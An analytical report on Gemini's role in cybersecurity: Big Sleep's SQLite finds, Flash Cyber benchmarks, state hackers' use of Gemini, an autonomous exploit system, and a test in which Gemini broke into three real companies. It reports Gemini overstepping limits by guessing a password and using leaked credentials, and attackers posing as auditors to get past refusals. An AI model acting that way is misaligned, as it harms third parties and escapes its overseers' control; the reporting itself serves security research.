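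The Naptime harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests from 5% to 100%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 1% on them with the original prompt, 40% with one Naptime attempt and 99% with 20. On harder memory-corruption tests, Naptime's tools helped Gemini only when it could retry. After the researchers removed an unintended easy solution, it scored 27% in one attempt with AddressSanitizer alone and 22% with all of Naptime. With 20 attempts, it scored 32% with AddressSanitizer alone and 58% with all of Naptime.

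Glazunov and Brand did not think this made the models useful to professionals yet. Each of the small test programs contained a bug, and the model always reached it through the same kind of input. In real software, much of the work is deciding where to look and working out what an attacker could control.

### The first SQLite flaw

By the autumn of 2024, Naptime had become Big Sleep, and its developers tried it on SQLite. To make it easier to know where to look, they used variant analysis, which starts from a known bug and searches for similar ones. According to Google Project Zero (2024), attackers often do this by hand, because a fix for one bug may leave a similar one in place.

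The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and discarded the trivial ones. It then gave the agent the description and text of a change and told it to look for related problems in the current version. In the successful run, Gemini 1.5 Pro started from a large change to the way SQLite plans certain queries. It tried to adapt a test that came with the change, but the test needed a component that was missing from its copy of SQLite. The agent searched the code for a substitute, wrote a new query using it, and crashed the program through a slightly different bug from the one it had been looking for. Its explanation had been vague until then, but after examining the crash, it described the cause accurately and wrote a report that the researchers considered almost ready to send.

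SQLite numbers the columns of a table from zero and uses −1 as a special code for a row's internal ID. The bug was in a function that did not allow for this code and ended up using −2 as a position in a short list. No such position exists, so a normal copy of SQLite would write to the memory just before the list and damage an address that the program needs a moment later. Project Zero judged that an attacker could probably exploit this. The developers fixed the bug on the day they received the report, before it had appeared in an official release.

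People had fuzzed SQLite for years, meaning they fed it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, but had not found the bug. The main reason was that one of the usual fuzzing set-ups left out the component with the bug, another contained an older version without the bug, and few people seemed to use a third that could have reached it.

Project Zero then fuzzed the right version for 150 hours of processor time and still did not find the bug. Fuzzers usually keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them further. That helped little here, because an input could reach the faulty function without coming any closer to the one value that broke it. This fuzzer was also poorly suited to database queries, since most random changes to a query make it invalid.

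The case is good evidence that the agent could find a bug that common methods had missed, but it does not show that AI was better than fuzzing. The Big Sleep team thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective. The agent also only triggered a crash and did not write an exploit that took control of anything.

### The finds since 2024

The next prominent case was CVE-2025-6965, another flaw in SQLite. (CVE numbers are the standard labels for publicly recorded vulnerabilities.) Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, wrote that only attackers had known about the flaw and that Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had been used to "directly foil" the exploitation of a flaw in the wild. Big Sleep again started with a lead, because Google's threat intelligence team had learned that attackers were planning to use a flaw in SQLite. According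 to Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to find the flaw by comparing two versions of the source code by hand, under time pressure.

Finding the flaw quickly was valuable if the attack was as close as Google believed. Outsiders cannot check how close it was, because neither Walker nor Joyce describes the attackers or the evidence of their plans. The case also shows the value of a good lead, since searching for one flaw that is known to exist is much easier than searching a program that may have none.

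Heather Adkins, Google's vice president for security, announced the batch of 20 flaws on 4 August 2025 (Çelebi, 2025, *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*). The affected programs included FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, and the image editor ImageMagick. A Google spokesperson, quoted by Slashdot, said that the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without human help and that a human expert had checked each report before Google sent it. That check protects maintainers, many of them volunteers, from false alarms. Google at first withheld the details so that attackers could not use them before the fixes were ready, so outsiders could not tell how serious the flaws were.

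Google lists Big Sleep's disclosed finds on a public tracker, but its most striking totals since then are for its own browser, Chrome. According to Google, Big Sleep found bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code in 2025, and the Chrome team built a new Gemini harness to look for bugs in early 2026. Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. SecurityWeek put the total for 2026 at over 1,800 by late July. One of the bugs found by AI had been in Chrome for 13 years and could let an attacker escape the sandbox that separates web pages from the rest of the computer.

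These totals count every bug Google fixed, including those that people or older tools found, and they depend on how hard Google looked. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a similar surge at companies that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warns that higher spending on the search may explain part of it. The Chrome figures leave little doubt that AI now finds many real flaws, but they can't show how much of the rise came from better Gemini models.

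### CodeMender and the Flash Cyber models

Someone has to fix each flaw that is found, so Google also built CodeMender, a repair agent it announced in October 2025. According to C# Corner, the agent traces a flaw to its cause, writes a patch, and passes it to other AI agents that look for mistakes. Human engineers make the final decision. A patch is harder to verify than a crash because it has to remove the flaw without breaking anything that users rely on, and no single test proves that it does.

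In July 2026, Google introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of its cheaper Flash model with extra training in finding, confirming and repairing flaws. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) argues that a small model suits this work because a large program has many paths to check. For the price of one long run of an expensive model, CodeMender can start many runs of a cheap one in different places. Google offered the model only to governments and trusted partners. Its successor, 3.8 Flash Cyber, followed on 2 September through the Fairwind Program, which had more than 650 partners at its launch (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*).

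Google's published scores for these models cover several different skills. CyberGym, the best-known test, uses 1,507 old vulnerabilities. Epoch AI explains that the model receives a description of each flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. This is closer to reproducing a known bug than to discovering a new one, although Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* calls CyberGym the standard benchmark for finding vulnerabilities. The scores SiliconANGLE gives for 3.8 Flash Cyber and its rival Claude Mythos 5 are so close to the maximum that the small gap between them means little.

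In two of the other tests, models had to actually discover flaws. One test gave them a fixed number of runs to search V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The other, an internal Google test, had the model search complex programs in 20 programming languages. CWE-Bench tests the repair of flaws.

The Flash Cyber announcements don't include a score on an exploitation benchmark, but Google DeepMind has published results on one, ExploitGym, for Gemini 4 Argon and its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. In ExploitGym, a model receives a description of a real flaw and has to exploit that flaw to run code of its choosing.

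| Test | What the model has to do | Results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 search | Find unknown flaws | 3.5 Flash Cyber: 55 confirmed; 3.5 Flash: 47; Claude Opus 4.6: 36 | Popa and Flynn |
| 20-language test | Find flaws in complex programs | 3.8 Flash Cyber: over 70% | Google |
| CyberGym | Trigger a flaw from its description | 3.8 Flash Cyber: 86.2%; Claude Mythos 5: 83.8% | SiliconANGLE |
| CWE-Bench | Repair a flaw | 3.8 Flash Cyber: 47.2%; a leading rival: 47.8% | Google |
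| ExploitGym | Turn a described flaw into control of a program | Argon: 42.0%; Carbon: 54.8% | Google DeepMind |

The V8 result is the most informative about discovery because it counts distinct, confirmed flaws that the models found in a large real program. Ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47 and the special training added only eight, so most of the skill was already in the general model. The comparison with Claude is less useful. In a related Chrome test, Google used Opus 4.6 because newer rival models refused the task, so the strongest competitors were missing.

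A single reported attempt can also include several model calls. For the earlier 3.5 Flash Cyber's CyberGym score, CodeMender called the model up to five times and combined the results into one report, which Google counted as one attempt. This measures the whole product fairly, but it is a poor way to compare the model itself with a rival that made one call.

Google also reports that Chrome's security engineers got 2.6 times as many correct patches from 3.8 Flash Cyber as from the best commercial models they tried. Another Google team reportedly used it to find a critical flaw in under two hours, when such research usually takes months. If the comparison is fair, the team completed that task far more than ten times faster than usual. But Google chose the example and does not say how many other two-hour searches found nothing.

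### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and carrying out an attack

Suppose an attacker discovers that a malformed picture crashes the image software on a newspaper's website. The attacker can perhaps use this to take the site offline for a few minutes. To take control, the attacker must shape the picture so precisely that the software runs instructions hidden in it instead of crashing. Modern systems make this hard by randomizing the layout of memory and blocking data from running as code.

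An attacker with a working exploit must still find out whether the newspaper uses the vulnerable version, upload the picture without setting off a filter, get from the web server to the machine that holds the reporters' sources, and copy the files unnoticed. Big Sleep's published finds cover only the discovery of a flaw and the crash that proves it.

In the cost survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, weaponisation, the phase that includes finding flaws and writing exploits, made up about 36% of an attack's cost on average. A model that eliminated this cost entirely would make the average attack about 1.6 times cheaper, far short of the tenfold reduction that defined the critical level when Google assessed Gemini 2.5. The saving would be larger for an attack that depends on several zero-days and smaller for the many attacks that use stolen passwords or flaws that already have a fix.

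Big Sleep also had help that most attackers lack on most targets. Its developers, who were among the world's best vulnerability researchers, gave it the source code and selected promising starting points. For CVE-2025-6965, they also had intelligence about what attackers were planning. An attacker targeting a bank's private software usually has none of its source code. But the code for open-source programs such as SQLite is available to everyone, and a well-funded group could hire experts to build a similar harness.

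Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model behind the first SQLite find, had failed all 13 professional-level Hack The Box challenges that year, yet it found an exploitable flaw in well-tested software once experts had built the right tools. Selection explains part of this difference, because a benchmark counts failures while a search needs only one success, and Google Project Zero did not report how many runs found nothing. But the case also shows that a low score with a general harness is weak evidence of what the model can do with a specialised one.

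Later work included both discovery and exploitation. Popa and Flynn report that Google's cloud researchers used 3.5 Flash Cyber to find several serious flaws in Google's systems within two hours. The model then wrote an exploit for a memory flaw in a sensitive service. The exploit worked every time and got past both protections described above. In at least one case, then, a small Gemini model did everything up to the point where an intruder would enter the system.

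The ExploitGym scores suggest that this was not a fluke. The benchmark contains 898 flaws, and its creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of them can be used to run an attacker's code. If the true figure is 65% and Google DeepMind scored its models on the full set, Argon exploited about 65% of the exploitable flaws and Carbon about 84%. The test switches off standard protections, which makes it easier than real exploitation in that respect.

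Evidence on complete attacks is older. Gemini 3 Pro scored zero on DeepMind's v2 challenges, which Epoch AI identifies as CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that other companies also use. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of its runs on that benchmark, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. The challenges were therefore solvable, and Gemini 3 Pro's zero reflected a real limit of that model in November 2025, when Gemini-based systems had been finding zero-days for a year.

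### Do these systems favour defenders?

Google has argued since the first SQLite find that AI of this kind gives defenders an advantage. If a developer finds a flaw before releasing the software, attackers never get to use it. Joyce adds that defenders own and control their systems, so they can scan everything and change what they find. Flaws are also finite. Epoch AI mentions curl, a data-transfer tool whose code is among the most heavily audited in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability.

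The objection is that attackers can use the same search for vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes these capabilities as an "equally powerful threat" in the wrong hands. Google trained its Cyber models with more emphasis on repair than on exploitation, but a model that can confirm a flaw by triggering it can do part of an attacker's work.

Which side gains more depends partly on how many flaws a program has. Suppose attackers and defenders each have a 60% chance of finding any given flaw, independently of each other. In a program with two flaws, attackers have an 84% chance of finding at least one if the defenders don't search. If the defenders search first and fix what they find, the chance falls to 42%. In a program with 50 flaws, attackers are almost certain to find one even if the defenders search first. Defenders do better if both sides use similar models, which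 tend to find the same flaws. Even then, a search helps a well-maintained program such as curl much more than a neglected one, because defenders have to find nearly all of a neglected program's flaws to keep any attackers out.

Speed matters even more, because a fix protects nobody until users install it, and in open-source software the fix itself shows attackers where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) describes Google's efforts to shorten this "patch gap" for Chrome. The gap is becoming more dangerous because an attacker can give an agent like Big Sleep every new security fix and ask which flaw it repaired. Big Sleep found its first SQLite flaw by studying a recent change to the code, and it found CVE-2025-6965 by comparing two versions.

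Finding flaws has also become faster than fixing them. Popa and Flynn give this as their reason for building a cheap model that can do both, and Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* describes funding to help open-source maintainers cope with a "flood of AI-generated findings". Google can assign engineers to a thousand Chrome bugs and update users' browsers automatically, but a volunteer maintaining a small program in the evenings can't do the same, nor can a hospital whose scanner runs on software that the manufacturer no longer supports.

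Defenders therefore have an advantage when they control their code and can update it quickly, but it is doubtful that many other organisations do. Restricted access is meant to give those organisations time. Fairwind partners must pass background checks, limit the model to their security staff and track who uses it. These restrictions help only until attackers have a comparable model, which may be soon. The start-up AISLE claims that some small models that anyone can download recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, but an attacker can use a small model to check a lot of code cheaply.

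## What have attackers, and Gemini itself, done outside the tests?

Hackers working for governments have used Gemini to research targets, write phishing messages and debug code. In January 2025, Google found that this mostly saved them time. By late 2026, Google was seeing attackers use AI to automate much larger parts of their work, though its published cases don't show that Gemini gave any of them a fundamentally new ability.

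Gemini has also broken into real systems without an attacker directing it. In May 2026, it entered the systems of three companies during a hacking test whose targets were supposed to be fictional.

### What attackers used Gemini for

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which catalogued the 12,000 attempts behind DeepMind's attack chains, published its first report on hostile use of Gemini in January 2025. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, Google identified state-backed groups from more than 20 countries that were using Gemini, but they had not found new techniques or vulnerabilities with it. SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) lists their main uses as reconnaissance, vulnerability research and writing content. China, Iran, Russia and North Korea were among the countries involved.

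Later reports give examples from most phases of an attack. The table draws on iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025*, @IT's *「攻撃者もAIリソースが欲しい」 Googleが暴く9つの最新AI悪用事例* (2026) and the May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Names such as APT31 are security companies' labels for the groups they track.

| Phase | Group or malware | Use of Gemini |
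|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Temp.HEX (China) | Researching and selecting targets |
| Weaponisation | APT31 (China) | Analysing vulnerabilities and planning tests of attacks |
| Delivery | APT42 (Iran) | Inventing personas and adapting messages to local readers |
| Installation | PROMPTSPY (Android malware) | Keeping the malware running on a phone |
| Command and control | APT27 (China) | Speeding up work on software that probably manages a network for hiding attackers' locations |

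Google says attackers most often use AI models as ordinary users do, for research and troubleshooting. It doesn't estimate how many hours this saves them, so outsiders can't use these examples to work out how much cheaper Gemini makes an attack.

Some groups posed as security professionals to get around Gemini's refusals. One said it was auditing a router's software and asked for help finding serious flaws. A genuine researcher might send the same request, so refusing all such requests would also make the model less useful to defenders.

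The PROMPTSPY malware shows that a model can help an attacker without being good at hacking. It sent a description of an infected phone's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, which replied with the place to tap. A hacking benchmark would not measure that kind of help. Google disabled the assets behind the malware and found no apps in the Play store that contained it.

### How Google's assessment changed

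| Google's report | Main assessment |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Attackers used Gemini mostly to save time |
| November 2025 | Attackers had begun using new AI-enabled malware in active operations |
| February 2026 | AI made attackers more productive at reconnaissance, deceiving people and developing malware |
| May 2026 | Attackers were moving towards "industrial-scale" use of AI, and criminals had a zero-day exploit that a model had probably helped develop |
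| September 2026 | Attackers were automating more steps, but Google had not seen fully autonomous operations against real targets |
| November 2026 | Attackers had fully automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities for the first time |

The change was less steady than it looks from the table's first and last rows. Google (2025) announced a "new operational phase" in November 2025 because some malware could now use AI to change its behaviour while running. But the February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again emphasised productivity gains. One of its examples was HONESTCUE, malware that prompted Gemini to write part of its code during an attack. According to @IT, Google thought HONESTCUE was still a small group's proof of concept.

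By September, there was stronger evidence of automation. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker, probably motivated by money, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal thousands of login details. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out the campaign in less than six hours. The AI managed the search for vulnerable systems and fixed problems as they arose. Google called the overall trend "a gradual maturation of tradecraft".

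Gemini had a more limited role in the September cases. A China-linked espionage group used it to design a system for automated break-ins, but Google saw only attempts to build the system and disabled the assets involved. Another China-linked group could switch between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex to write exploits and phishing messages, so losing access to Gemini alone might not have hindered that group much.

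### The zero-day of May 2026

On 11 May 2026, Google disclosed the clearest case of AI helping criminals with an expensive part of an attack, though it probably didn't involve Gemini. Well-known criminal groups had planned a mass attack using a zero-day in a popular open-source system administration tool. The flaw let an attacker who already had a valid username and password skip the second login check, two-factor authentication.

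The main published evidence of AI use is the exploit script. It had the tidy format of a textbook example, a lot of explanatory text and an invented severity score for the flaw. Based on signs like these, Google concluded with high confidence that a model had helped find the flaw and turn it into an exploit.

The evidence that AI wrote the script is stronger than the evidence that AI found the flaw. A person could have found the flaw by reading the code and then asked a model to write the script, which would have left the same traces. Google's argument for AI discovery is based on the type of flaw, an exception written by the developer that contradicted the program's own security rule. A fuzzer would probably miss this because nothing crashes, but a language model can compare what the code does with what the developer seems to have intended. The argument is plausible, though human reviewers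 can make the same comparison.

Google didn't name the model. An Associated Press report published by WTOP says it was most likely neither Gemini nor Claude Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, which was causing alarm at the time. If so, restricting Mythos did not stop the criminals from getting useful help from another model.

According to the same report, Google stopped the operation before it caused any damage, but Google itself wrote only that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with the exploit. The case is good evidence that AI can help criminals obtain a zero-day, but it doesn't show how much time or money they saved.

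### Exploits without a human operator

In September 2026, Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. By 16 November, it had found a system called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* explains that the system compares popular web applications before and after a security update to find the flaw that the update fixed, then writes an exploit and runs it. It uses several language models, some from leading AI companies and some running on the operator's own machines.

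The system therefore relies on the patch gap, the time before users install a fix. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that Google considers language models especially effective here, because the attacker can focus on a few sources, such as the old and new code. Finding a zero-day requires a much broader search.

The evidence is less clear than Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* suggests in calling the discovery the first observed attack of its kind. The server held stolen data and scripts for exploring a network and keeping access to it, but NDTV points out that Google has not established that one of the system's own exploits led to the theft. Google's claim of full automation covers finding and exploiting flaws, not every phase of an attack.

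The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, which are much less critical than high-impact targets such as power grids. The closest match in Google's rules was the level for automated attacks on poorly defended organisations, but Google dropped that level in 2025.

Google has also confirmed that attackers used at least two freely available AI attack frameworks against live targets. According to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, such frameworks "currently trade stealth for velocity". This seriously limits them against an organisation that monitors its network closely, but much less against a school with nobody watching. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier.

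Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a much larger scale, though not necessarily with new methods. An increase in scale can do great harm even if no single attack becomes more sophisticated.

The counts of exploits are harder to interpret. NTN24 reports an average of 8 zero-day exploits a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026 until August, when there were 22. One month is too short to establish a trend, and the totals don't show how many of the exploits involved AI. The counts also miss some of AI's effects. After two fixes for the programming language PHP in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, probably written by language models, and defenders had to spend time checking them.

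### How much misuse can Google see?

Google's reports draw on misuse it detects on Gemini, Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, and activity in criminal communities, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous*. Google can therefore study what people ask Gemini, but it has to infer much of what they do with competitors' models.

Attackers can make their activity on Gemini hard to follow. Google found groups using services that combine many accounts from different AI companies, and tools that create disposable accounts automatically. If a group divided its work on an attack among 20 accounts, each account might contain only a few ordinary programming questions, and Google would recognise the attack only if it connected the accounts. If the group runs a downloaded model on its own computers, no AI company sees the prompts.

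Some of the best evidence comes from attackers' mistakes. Besides exploit_agent, Google found another exposed server with an AI-assisted system for managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. More careful attackers would have kept such systems hidden, so real attacks probably involve more automation than Google's examples suggest, though nobody knows how much more.

Google also has a commercial interest in how it describes the threat, because it benefits when customers fear AI attacks and when those attacks involve another company's model. On the day of its November report, it promoted a Gemini-based defence product in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026). These incentives are no reason to dismiss its findings, which include technical details that other security researchers can examine.

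The reports also lag behind model releases. The November edition mainly covers the third quarter of 2026, which ended before Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October. It therefore provides almost no evidence about misuse of Argon. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the critical level, which was a first for a Gemini model.

### Gemini's break-ins during a test

In May 2026, Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models, ran a capture-the-flag exercise in which Gemini had to steal information from a fictional company. A mistake in the set-up gave the model internet access, and it entered the systems of three real companies.

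Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that in one case, Gemini guessed the password of a real company that shared its name with a fictional one. In the other two cases, Gemini found working login details in public repositories.

Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. The public learned of them on 18 September, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported them and Google confirmed the report.

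Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini thought the websites were part of the test. "In all three of these instances, the model stopped," she said in a statement quoted by TechCentral.ie. She added that Google had made sure the three companies knew and had worked with the tester on changes to its procedures. Gemini reportedly took no information from the systems (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

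Irregular said this was the same issue it had already reported. Its tests had led to similar break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Irregular told journalists that it had notified all the relevant AI labs and fixed all known problems on its side.

The three companies remain unnamed. Adkins's statement also doesn't give the version of Gemini, how long it had access or how many test runs Irregular examined. Without the number of runs, outsiders can't calculate how often the model did this.

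TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that Gemini stopped after recognising that the organisations were real. For this reason, Google reportedly did not treat the incidents as misalignment. But Gemini had already gained unauthorised access by then. The fact that it stopped is also little reassurance about misuse, because a criminal wants the model to attack a real company, so finding that the target is real would not be a sign that the model had misunderstood its task.

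The break-ins are evidence that some of the skills in the hacking tests work on real systems. In two of the three cases, Gemini found the login details itself, without the password lists that some of DeepMind's 2024 prompts had pointed to. But these systems were weakly protected, and using a working password found in a public place takes little skill. The published accounts mention no new exploit and no attempt to avoid detection.

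An attacker might still save a lot of money by having a model do this many times. In an invented example, 1% of companies have left a working password online. A model that checks 10,000 companies at $1 each gets into 100 of them, at $100 per break-in. A person who earns $50 an hour and needs an hour for each company costs $5,000 per break-in, 50 times as much. Irregular's test did not measure such a saving, and logging in to 100 badly protected companies is very different from disrupting a power grid.
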